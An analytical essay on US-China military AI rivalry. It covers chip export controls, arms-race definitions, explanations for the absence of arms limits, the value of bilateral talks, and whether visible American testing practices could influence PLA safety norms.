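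| Date | American step | Nearest meeting of the presidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips and the tools to make them | Bali, five weeks later |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, to close loopholes | San Francisco area, four weeks later |
| December 2024 | Controls on memory chips for AI | Lima, two weeks earlier |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chip | Busan, less than six weeks earlier |
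| November 2026 | Limits on renting advanced chips abroad | Shenzhen, three days later |

The latest rules address a gap in the earlier ones, under which a Chinese company could rent time in a data centre abroad on a chip it could not import. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China's main leverage is its mineral exports. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024 and later suspended the ban, but the suspension was due to end in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

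Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few because it was building its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the small number of orders suggests that China is not desperate for chips, because otherwise it would buy the ones it was allowed to.

Chip controls probably slow Chinese chatbots and large-scale intelligence analysis more than Chinese drones. Training a large language model takes thousands of advanced chips, but software that recognises a tank can run on much smaller hardware inside a drone. The controls also don't completely stop the Chinese military from getting chips. Reuters found PLA-linked tenders that asked for restricted Nvidia chips, though a tender doesn't show that anyone delivered them.

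### Whether this is an arms race

Paul Scharre of CNAS, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, thinks "arms race" is the wrong term. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Texas National Security Review, 2021), he starts from the scholarly definition. Two rivals are in an arms race when each builds up its forces unusually fast because of the other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914.

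Scharre argues that military AI did not meet the definition of an arms race in 2021, partly because spending was too small. The estimated $5 billion for American research was about 0.7% of a defence budget of over $700 billion. He also argues that AI is a general technology like electricity or the computer, rather than a weapon, so armies that adopt it are modernising, whether or not they have a rival. He still thinks the competition is dangerous, because armies could rush untested systems into service and AI could make fighting too fast for people to control.

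The figures have grown since then, but they do not establish whether the two countries are in an arms race. The $13.4 billion request for autonomy was about 1.4% of the Pentagon's 2026 request of roughly $962 billion. That is twice Scharre's percentage, but the newer figure includes whole aircraft. One common test for an arms race, from Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), requires both states to raise military spending or personnel by at least 8% a year for three years. China's official budget grew by just over 7% each year from 2022 to 2025, slightly below that threshold, and American spending grew more slowly.

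Tests based on total spending could miss a race in AI, though. Suppose a country spends $9 billion of a $900 billion budget on military AI and doubles that amount every year while the rest of its budget stays the same. After three years it spends $72 billion on AI, eight times as much, but its total budget has grown by only 7%, or about 2.3% a year, which the usual test would not count as unusual.

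An arms race, by definition, also requires each side to build because of the other. Hicks's reason for Replicator meets that condition on the American side, but Chinese purchases are harder to trace to a particular American programme. "Arms race" is a fair description of the competition in cheap drones, where both sides want large numbers and at least one openly builds against the other. The term is misleading for software that schedules repairs, which any large army would want, so "military competition in AI" is more accurate for the whole.

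The choice of words has some practical effect. Frudd reports that Trump told reporters after Shenzhen, "whoever wins SI wins". In an assurance game, talk like that can lead the two sides to rush their systems instead of testing them. Scharre's critics could fairly answer that politicians would talk this way whatever scholars called the rivalry.

### Five explanations for the lack of restraint

The simplest explanation is that both armies expect AI to help them win. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Replicator was meant to offset China's advantage in numbers. The agreements also fit this explanation. The one pledge that both governments wrote down covers a decision that neither wanted to hand over to a machine, and they have made no written pledge about drones, which both want.

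But nuclear launch is also where both sides most fear an accident, so the Lima statement could equally be evidence that shared fear leads to agreement. AI in nuclear early warning would be a better test, because it offers a real advantage (more time to react) but also risks a terrible accident. If Washington and Beijing agreed on limits there, fear would seem to outweigh expected advantage, but if they kept refusing even after a serious false alarm, expected advantage would be the better explanation. Liao expects fatal AI mistakes to keep happening until one is bad enough to make everyone reconsider.

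The record supports the second explanation, that compliance is too hard to check, less than its popularity suggests. If this were the main obstacle, the two governments should have agreed on rules for conduct they can see, such as how close drones may fly to a rival's ships, but they haven't. They did agree on human control over nuclear use, which neither can check. Verification probably matters more for limits on useful weapons, because nobody gives those up on trust. One test would be to offer both governments two rules that restrict their forces about equally, one visible from outside and one hidden in software. If they accepted only the visible rule, checking would be the problem, and if they rejected both, it would not.

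Export controls have made Beijing angrier, and the Chinese delegation spent part of the only meeting, in Geneva, complaining about them. But the controls can't have started the military competition, since China's 2019 defence white paper described warfare as moving towards "intelligent" forms three years before the first broad controls. They also haven't reliably stopped the two sides from talking. The presidents met weeks after the 2022 controls and again weeks after the 2023 controls. In November 2026 the two navies opened talks in Shanghai two days after the new chip rules, and Xi embraced Trump at the airport on the same day.

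Trump's decision to allow H200 sales is close to a natural experiment on whether distrust over chips was holding back agreement. The two countries started an AI dialogue within ten months, which fits that explanation. However, they were also settling their trade dispute at the time, so it is impossible to say which mattered. A Chinese offer of specific military limits in exchange for chips would be clearer evidence, but no such offer is public.

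Domestic politics explains American diplomacy better than it explains American weapons programmes. The US changed its votes at the UN when Trump replaced Biden, but both governments pursued autonomous weapons. Biden's started the Replicator programme, and Trump's plans a new command for autonomous warfare. In September Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", but by November he wanted "joint guardrails". In between, his party suffered setbacks in the midterm elections, where voters from both parties opposed unlimited construction of data centres. He also told Fox News that he would accept reasonable rules, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

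Congress could restrain military AI or intensify the rivalry with China. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and soldiers' own skills as the military adopts AI, but Congress has not passed them. William Yang of the International Crisis Group also expects Democrats to demand stricter chip controls. If Congress wrote the rules on human judgment into law and the weapons programmes slowed, domestic politics would look more important than it does now. The same test is hard to apply to China, where the leadership's disagreements are mostly hidden from outsiders.

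The last explanation is that the institutions are too new. When the presidents met in Shenzhen, the dialogue was two months old and two and a half years had passed since the Geneva talks. The American and Soviet navies took five years to get from the collisions of 1967 to the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Newness is a reasonable excuse for the unfinished incident channel but a poor one for the absence of limits on weapons, because nobody has put such limits on the dialogue's agenda.

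The explanation that the dialogue has achieved little because it is young can't be tested unless someone sets a date. For instance, if youth is the only problem, the dialogue should have a written definition of an incident, named contacts on each side and at least one practice call by the end of 2027. If it has none of these after two more summits, its age doesn't explain the lack of progress.

Of the five factors, expected military advantage accounts for the most. It explains why the programmes continued in both countries, under two American presidents, and before and after the chip controls. Because compliance is difficult to check, that advantage is harder to give up in negotiations. Export controls and domestic politics seem to have more effect on how the two governments talk than on what they build. This ranking rests mostly on American evidence, and Chinese archives could change it.

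### Whether the talks are worth having

The best case for the talks is that they could bring modest gains. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work on the National Security Council, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. China is close enough to the United States in AI to think it can catch up, so it is reluctant to accept limits. McGuire still thinks dialogue can help each government understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University considers a conversation about risks the most realistic goal for now, and Sisson said that even a small agreement could be a basis for later ones.

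On a more sceptical view, such talks weaken US leverage. That leverage comes from controlling chips that China wants, and once a president wants a successful summit, Beijing can ask for looser export controls in return for attending. Talks on testing could also teach Chinese developers something useful, which is the danger RAND sees in sharing safety methods. A promise to keep people involved in decisions might bind American officers more tightly than Chinese ones, because American officers answer to lawyers and a free press.

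Evidence supports the first part of this argument. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration had frozen new technology controls on China to protect trade talks and prepare a meeting with Xi. That November, as part of the trade truce, the administration suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needed to stop further controls and that "Trump is Xi's best option".

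However, the United States made these concessions for trade, before the AI dialogue existed. The evidence since then points the other way. The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules three days before Shenzhen, and Bessent insisted in his CNBC interview that human involvement in military operations had nothing to do with the competition, in which the United States "must stay ahead". Zhu Feng of Nanjing University also concluded that the summit would not change Washington's decision to compete with China.

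How much leverage Washington loses depends on what the talks cover. Neither a phone number for reporting a runaway program nor a shared definition of an incident gives Beijing anything to bargain with. Detailed exchanges on how to test advanced models carry more risk, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information. The critics would have a much stronger case if Washington delayed a chip rule to keep the AI dialogue going. Whether it would do so may become clear soon, because the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

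## What Chinese writings show about American influence, and whether it could promote safer norms

The United States may have some influence over Chinese military AI even without a negotiated agreement. Chinese officers and engineers read what the American armed forces publish and track what they build. If China copies American weapons programmes, it might also copy American safety practices.

### The proposal

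Zeng makes this case in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*. It needs three premises:

- Chinese military planners pay close attention to the United States.
- What they see there changes what China plans.
- If the American military visibly treats testing and human control as part of being good at AI, Chinese planners will come to see them that way too.

Zeng offers evidence mainly for the claims about attention and planning. The claim about safety is closer to a hope, and it depends on American practice being worth copying in the long term. Zeng also accepts that American norms have affected China's position "for better or worse", so bad practices could spread the same way.

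Three CNAS researchers make a related argument in *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, published in Breaking Defense. They expect that sharing American testing practices would influence how armed forces around the world adopt AI. Sharing them could have this effect even if Chinese planners stopped admiring the United States, because nobody wants accidents.

### How closely Chinese authors watch the United States

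Zeng searched CNKI, China's largest academic database, for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, and found 140 from 1988 to 2022. Most were by officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Zeng reviewed them all and used software to count words. Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, and the articles name it more often than all other countries combined.

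Chinese authors wrote little on the subject until 2015. Zeng links the rapid growth after that to American successes. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to keep its military lead through new technology. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. (Zeng counts this as an American success, although DeepMind is based in London.)

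The most cited of the 140 articles explains how AlphaGo works and what armies could do with the technology. One of its authors, Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, wrote elsewhere that China could gradually catch up in equipment and information networks, but that with AI "war may not give you time to catch up".

The counts are good evidence that Chinese authors follow the United States, but weaker evidence that American AI particularly interests them, because Zeng did not compare AI with other military subjects. Chinese articles about tanks might mention the United States just as often, since its armed forces publish so much.

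It also matters what Chinese authors study, and the phrases in which they most often mention the "USA" suggest that they mainly study what American forces can do. These phrases include "American research", "American navy" and "American combat", but none are about testing or safety. However, a list of common phrases could easily miss a subject that authors raise only now and then.

Zeng's sample ends in 2022. For *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 PLA-linked journals and newspapers. They found that the PLA still measures itself against the United States and wants to match or surpass it by mid-century. One professor at a PLA university wrote of opening "a new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries.

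A country that expects to overtake the one it imitates may lose interest in imitating it. But China's ambition to overtake is probably not new. Bresnick (2024), in *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, quotes a PLA lieutenant general who had called AI a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. Zeng, by contrast, found that Chinese writings up to 2022 were mostly about catching up.

### What they worry about

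Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and looked most closely at 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of those, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The rest had other authors or gave no affiliation.

He recorded the concerns and recommendations in each of the 59. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so he treated advice to improve something as a sign that the author thought it was weak. This is sensible, but it may exaggerate some problems, because an engineer who makes sensors, for example, has a professional interest in recommending better ones.

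Many of these writers distrusted AI in war. They worried that AI could attack their own side, kill civilians, or start or escalate a war. They also criticised the PLA's standards and testing. So some Chinese specialists already want what the proposal would have the United States teach.

Their concern does not seem to have made Chinese forces more careful in general. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict* summarises an article in which Bresnick describes the fear of uncontrollable escalation, even to nuclear war. The article also says China is taking more military risks and is reluctant to manage crises with the United States responsibly.

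Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the writers they sampled paid little attention to escalation. These writers worried about scarce data, weak algorithms, hidden backdoors and commanders who know little about AI, but paid little attention to AI that acts outside human control.

The difference could have several causes. Bresnick selected his 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, and many of their authors worked outside the PLA. Wang and colleagues used PLA-linked publications from later years, when censorship may have been stricter. Researchers could test these explanations by applying one set of coding rules to the same journals from 2020 to 2025. If discussion of escalation shrank over that period, that would be a bad sign, because engineers have more trouble fixing a danger when they aren't allowed to write about it.

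Zeng found that caution was rare, though Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in one article that adopting AI on the basis of vague hopes could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The samples are not comparable enough to estimate what share of Chinese specialists agree with Li and Du.

None of these studies shows what senior commanders think. Bresnick does not claim that the writers he studied influence the PLA, and some of them may not know about its latest systems. A survey of officers would be more direct, but there seems to be no published survey on AI safety, and officers would hardly feel free to criticise their own equipment in one.

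### Shared words in civilian rules

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares the two countries using 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents, nearly all of them civilian. The researchers labelled 430 passages by the risk or type of governance discussed. Two of them then separately rated how far the countries agreed on each subject, and settled differences in their ratings by discussion.

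The study found strong agreement between China and the United States on reliability. Agreement on robustness was only moderate, because the Chinese documents mention it without clearly using the American definition. Agreement was also moderate on evaluating models and testing them against deliberate attack, and weak on risk assessments and disclosing information. Experts from the two countries could probably discuss how to test a system more easily than they could agree to publish the results.

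Agreement does not show that one country influenced the other. NIST took its definitions of reliability and robustness from an international technical standard, which Chinese engineers can also read directly. The American side of the comparison has also changed. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked an important one, President Biden's order on AI.

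The word "safety" can also mislead. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that Chinese regulators have so far understood AI model safety mainly as regime security. Under one standard, developers must sample 4,000 items from a source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% are "illegal and negative". This rule restricts political content in chatbots' answers and would not keep a drone from mistaking a tractor for a tank.

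### What officials say, and to whom

China's best-known official text on military AI is the position paper it submitted to the CCW in December 2021. In it, China asks all countries, especially major powers, to develop and use military AI prudently and responsibly. Qi, who describes the paper in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), sees this as similar in spirit to American principles.

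Defence Minister Dong Jun took the same position in September 2026 at the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing. He called for stronger risk assessment, the sharing of experience and new rules, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Its report does not mention any offer by the PLA to share its own experience.

Wang and colleagues report that PLA Daily, the Chinese military's main newspaper, published one or two articles a month on how AI can strengthen "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. One major general wrote that intelligent systems could make "instant kills" possible.

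The two messages can be consistent, and the Pentagon also promises both speed and responsibility. But diplomats write position papers for foreign governments, so a new phrase about safety in one is weak evidence that the PLA has changed. An article in PLA Daily praising a unit that rejected a faulty drone would be better evidence, because its readers are the people who would have to do the same.

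Statements by civilian scientists are even further from military practice. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected warnings from both countries about AI escaping human control. They looked only for statements that acknowledged such risks, so their collection can't show how common the concern is. They also didn't study military uses.

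### Cases of imitation

Evidence that China copied an American safety practice would support the proposal much better than any count of words. The table lists American steps after which China took, or could have taken, a similar step.

| American step | Later Chinese step | Gap | Another possible explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House reports on AI, October 2016 | National AI plan, July 2017 | 9 months | China had issued an earlier AI plan in May 2016 |
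| Army concept of "multi-domain operations", December 2018 | "Multi-domain precision warfare", 2021, as the Pentagon describes it | 2 to 3 years | Older PLA ideas about disabling an enemy's networks |
| AI beats an F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight, August 2020 | State media report a similar Chinese result, June 2021 | 10 months | Any modern air force might try this |
| Pentagon principles on AI ethics, February 2020 | Position paper on military AI, December 2021 | 22 months | Both countries had accepted CCW principles in 2019 |
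| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, November 2012 | No public equivalent | 14 years so far | China may have secret rules |

China's national AI plan is the best-documented case of American influence. Zeng cites analysts who found similarities to the White House reports, from broad goals to policy details. A common cause could explain the timing, because AlphaGo had excited governments everywhere and Canada announced a national AI strategy in March 2017. A common cause explains the similar details less well, so China probably copied some of them.

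This case also gives the proposal some support on safety. One of the 2016 American documents, a research plan, included the goal of making AI safe and secure, and the Chinese plan called for a system to supervise and evaluate AI safety. Safety aims can therefore spread along with ambitions. But both plans were mainly civilian, and a sentence about safety is easy to add to a long list of goals.

A common source explains China's position paper better than American influence does. In 2019, CCW members accepted the principles that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons and that risk assessment should be part of design and testing, so China did not need to learn these ideas from the Pentagon.

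China's lack of an equivalent to Directive 3000.09 counts against the proposal that American influence could promote safer norms. Chinese scholars know the directive, and Qi presents it as institutionalised American restraint. Yet China has published nothing like it in 14 years, although it followed some American programmes within months.

Five cases are too few to be conclusive, and the result would change if China has secret rules. There is reasonable evidence so far that American plans and programmes influence Chinese ones, but almost none that American safety rules influence the PLA.

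### Four ways to set an example

The simplest way for the United States to promote safer norms is to test its own weapons where others can see it. Suppose the US Army announces that it has delayed a drone for a year because the drone mistook tractors for tanks in snow. PLA engineers would learn that the Americans test in snow and that a failed test can stop a programme, but they would learn little about how the drone recognises tanks.

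If the American announcement influenced China, more Chinese AI tenders would require trials in unfamiliar conditions or against deliberate deception. Researchers would need to compare these with tenders for ordinary vehicles, because general reform could also produce an increase. Suppose the share of AI tenders with such a requirement rose from 10% to 25% after the announcement, while the share for ordinary vehicles rose from 10% to 20%. General reform would probably account for 10 of the 15 percentage points, and the American example might explain the other five.

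Washington could also publish its methods and some of its failures. After the false report about the Chinese ship, for instance, it could release a procedure for testing whether intelligence officers notice planted errors. The release would have succeeded if a Chinese military standard adopted the procedure, or if PLA researchers published an article on how their own officers performed. A citation in a Chinese journal would not be enough, because Chinese authors cite American work all the time.

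A PLA account of one of its own AI accidents would be the clearest sign of American influence, but also the least likely. Siddiqui and colleagues found weak agreement on disclosure, which suggests that China would copy a test method sooner than American openness about failures. Copying a test method would still make China's systems safer, although outsiders would find it harder to tell.

Unofficial talks between experts are a slower route. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds since October 2019 and produced three reports on AI terms. Qi writes that such dialogues have had "tangible policy impact", but gives no example. One possible example is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, though its wording was not new.

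Qi also proposes a short list of information the two governments should exchange after an AI incident. It includes when the incident happened, which sector it affected, how confident each side is about the cause, any signs of deception, and what each side has done to contain the incident. If the governments adopted this list for the official incident channel, experts would have influenced both of them. But because the idea came from a Chinese scholar, its adoption would not be evidence of American influence on China.

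That would require a procedure proposed by Americans to appear in PLA rules. Serving officers from Chinese test units would probably have to join the talks first. Sun Chenghao, who takes part in such talks, advises both governments to build on the principles they share rather than rush into "substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". Wang and colleagues suggest that experts could discuss the subjects missing from PLA journals, such as escalation. These discussions would at least bring those subjects to the attention of people who advise the Chinese government.

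The last way is for Washington to make a public commitment and invite Beijing to match it. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from other countries and from ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Both governments had good reason to want tighter control of these weapons as the Soviet Union fell apart, so China may feel less need to respond on AI.

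Directive 3000.09 already names the American officials who must approve certain autonomous weapons, and Washington could ask China for a modest commitment to name its own. The request would succeed if China issued a document naming an office and the grounds on which it can reject a weapon. Another promise to keep AI under human control would not show any change, since China has been making that promise for years.

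Visible testing is the best of these options, because the United States would get more dependable weapons even if nobody in China paid attention. The expert talks take few enough resources to be worth continuing, but they are unlikely to change how the PLA tests its weapons unless people who run tests take part.

### Why the example might not work

The United States also sets an example of haste. Zeng's own evidence shows that American ambition caused anxiety in China and calls to catch up. Chinese authors read the Third Offset as an attempt to widen the gap, and one concluded that China "urgently needs to catch up". If they follow American policy as closely today, they will have noticed Hegseth's orders to move faster.

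A defender of the proposal could fairly reply that this shows how much American conduct matters, and that Washington should therefore change it. But the Pentagon is currently rejecting that advice. A few well-publicised tests would have to compete for attention with new weapons and speeches about winning the race. Qi writes that each side often sees the other's new deployments as pressure to devote equal or greater resources to catching up.

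Chinese planners might also suspect that American calls for more testing are meant to slow China down while it is trying to catch up. An earlier review of Chinese journals by CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Bresnick works, gives them further reason for suspicion. It advised Washington to ease Chinese fears of escalation and avoid racing towards unproven weapons, but presented this as part of a strategy to "contain Chinese military AI development", along with limits on the PLA's access to data, staff and chips.

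This objection is a strong one against American advice, but it applies less to what the United States does itself. As in the worked game, a state can easily dismiss a warning from a rival that isn't backed by action. A rival that delays its own drone gives something up, which makes its message harder to fake. Washington would do better to publish what it does at home and let the PLA draw its own conclusions.

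That requires the United States to have a good record to show, and its record has weakened. It has voted against UN texts on military AI, stayed out of the A Coruña declaration and cut its independent testing office. The CNAS researchers point out that earlier American steps, including guidelines on responsible AI in 2021, were largely nonpartisan, so the present government could take them up again.

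Some American analysts doubt that even a very good American example would influence China. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) rates the potential for cooperation on norms of conflict as low and calls China's safety culture "deficient". It argues that the United States should extend its lead in AI as far as possible, because rivals with nearly equal capabilities would probably lower their standards to compete. Still, it recommends that Washington do more diplomatic work on responsible military AI.

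Bresnick's evidence complicates the claim about safety culture, because many Chinese specialists do worry about unsafe systems but may lack the power to slow their development. An American example could help them argue their case at home. For example, an engineer who wants another six months of trials could tell a general that the US Army does the same, just as earlier authors used American progress to argue for more spending.

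A deeper problem with the proposal is that safer systems are often better weapons. The Chinese writers Bresnick studied want trustworthy AI partly because untrustworthy AI may be less effective in war. This makes it easier to persuade the PLA that careful testing is part of military competence. But the argument works only where safety and effectiveness go together. It could, for example, persuade the PLA to fix a drone that misses tanks in snow.

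It would help much less with the imagined border incident, where the drone worked perfectly and its laser frightened a tank crew. Keeping the drone away from the border would make it less useful, and an army that sees safety as a form of competence has no reason to accept that. The United States would have to show restraint with a system that works. For example, it could announce that its drones will not point lasers at another country's forces in peacetime, and then follow that rule where Chinese forces can see it. Announcing the rule would give away as little as sharing the design of an early nuclear lock.

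Finally, China may become more careful for reasons of its own. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, suggests that the PLA's centralised decision-making may limit its use of software that supports commanders. The Communist Party insists on controlling the army, so it also has reason to distrust machines that act unpredictably. If China publishes strict test rules, the cause could as easily be an accident known only inside the PLA as American influence, though American officials will be tempted to take the credit.

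These domestic reasons make American influence harder to measure, but an American example could still help. People usually adopt a foreign practice more readily when it solves a problem they already have. The Chinese writers in Bresnick's study complain about weak testing, so an American example has the best chance of influencing how China tests its systems. Limits on where a working weapon may be deployed have fewer supporters in the Chinese journals, so the United States would probably need an agreement to secure them.

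### Chinese proposals for changing American perceptions

Chinese scholars have their own ideas about how Americans should think about the competition. In her reply to Sisson, Xiao writes that China sees American export controls and talk of "winning the AI race" as an attempt to contain it and deny it a legitimate right to progress. She wants both countries to stop treating the competition as a struggle for survival, say clearly which subjects are too sensitive for cooperation, and then stop adding to the list.

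In the 2026 collection, Xiao and colleagues place more of the responsibility on Washington. Xiao writes that cooperation requires "a shift in mindset" in Washington. Sun suggests that the two countries should see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. Qi is less hopeful about changing minds. He thinks the rivalry is worse than a security dilemma, because both governments want to use AI to gain an advantage, not only to protect what they have. If he is right, clearing up misunderstandings would help less than Xiao expects.

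Dong Ting, another contributor, notes that many people now ask chatbots about US-China relations, and that the chatbots may repeat unreliable material from the internet. She suggests that each country publish more of its official records in a form that software can easily read. This could correct some false claims. But official records are not always accurate, and publishing more of them could also lead American chatbots to repeat Chinese government positions and Chinese chatbots to repeat American ones.

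China is trying to persuade Americans directly. In spring 2026 two Chinese AI experts spoke by video at a Capitol Hill panel hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders and praised China's contributions to AI safety. Wong and Fedasiuk treat such efforts as part of a campaign to write the world's AI rules in China's favour. They say the engagement may be "more performative than substantive", but that China would still gain diplomatically while the United States stays away.

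When Chinese experts recommend safety, Wong and Fedasiuk, two well-informed Americans, look first for a competitive motive. Chinese officers will probably do the same with American advice, including the proposal. The two Americans would be easier to convince if China published test results or the rules its own weapons must meet, and the PLA could reasonably ask the same of the Pentagon.
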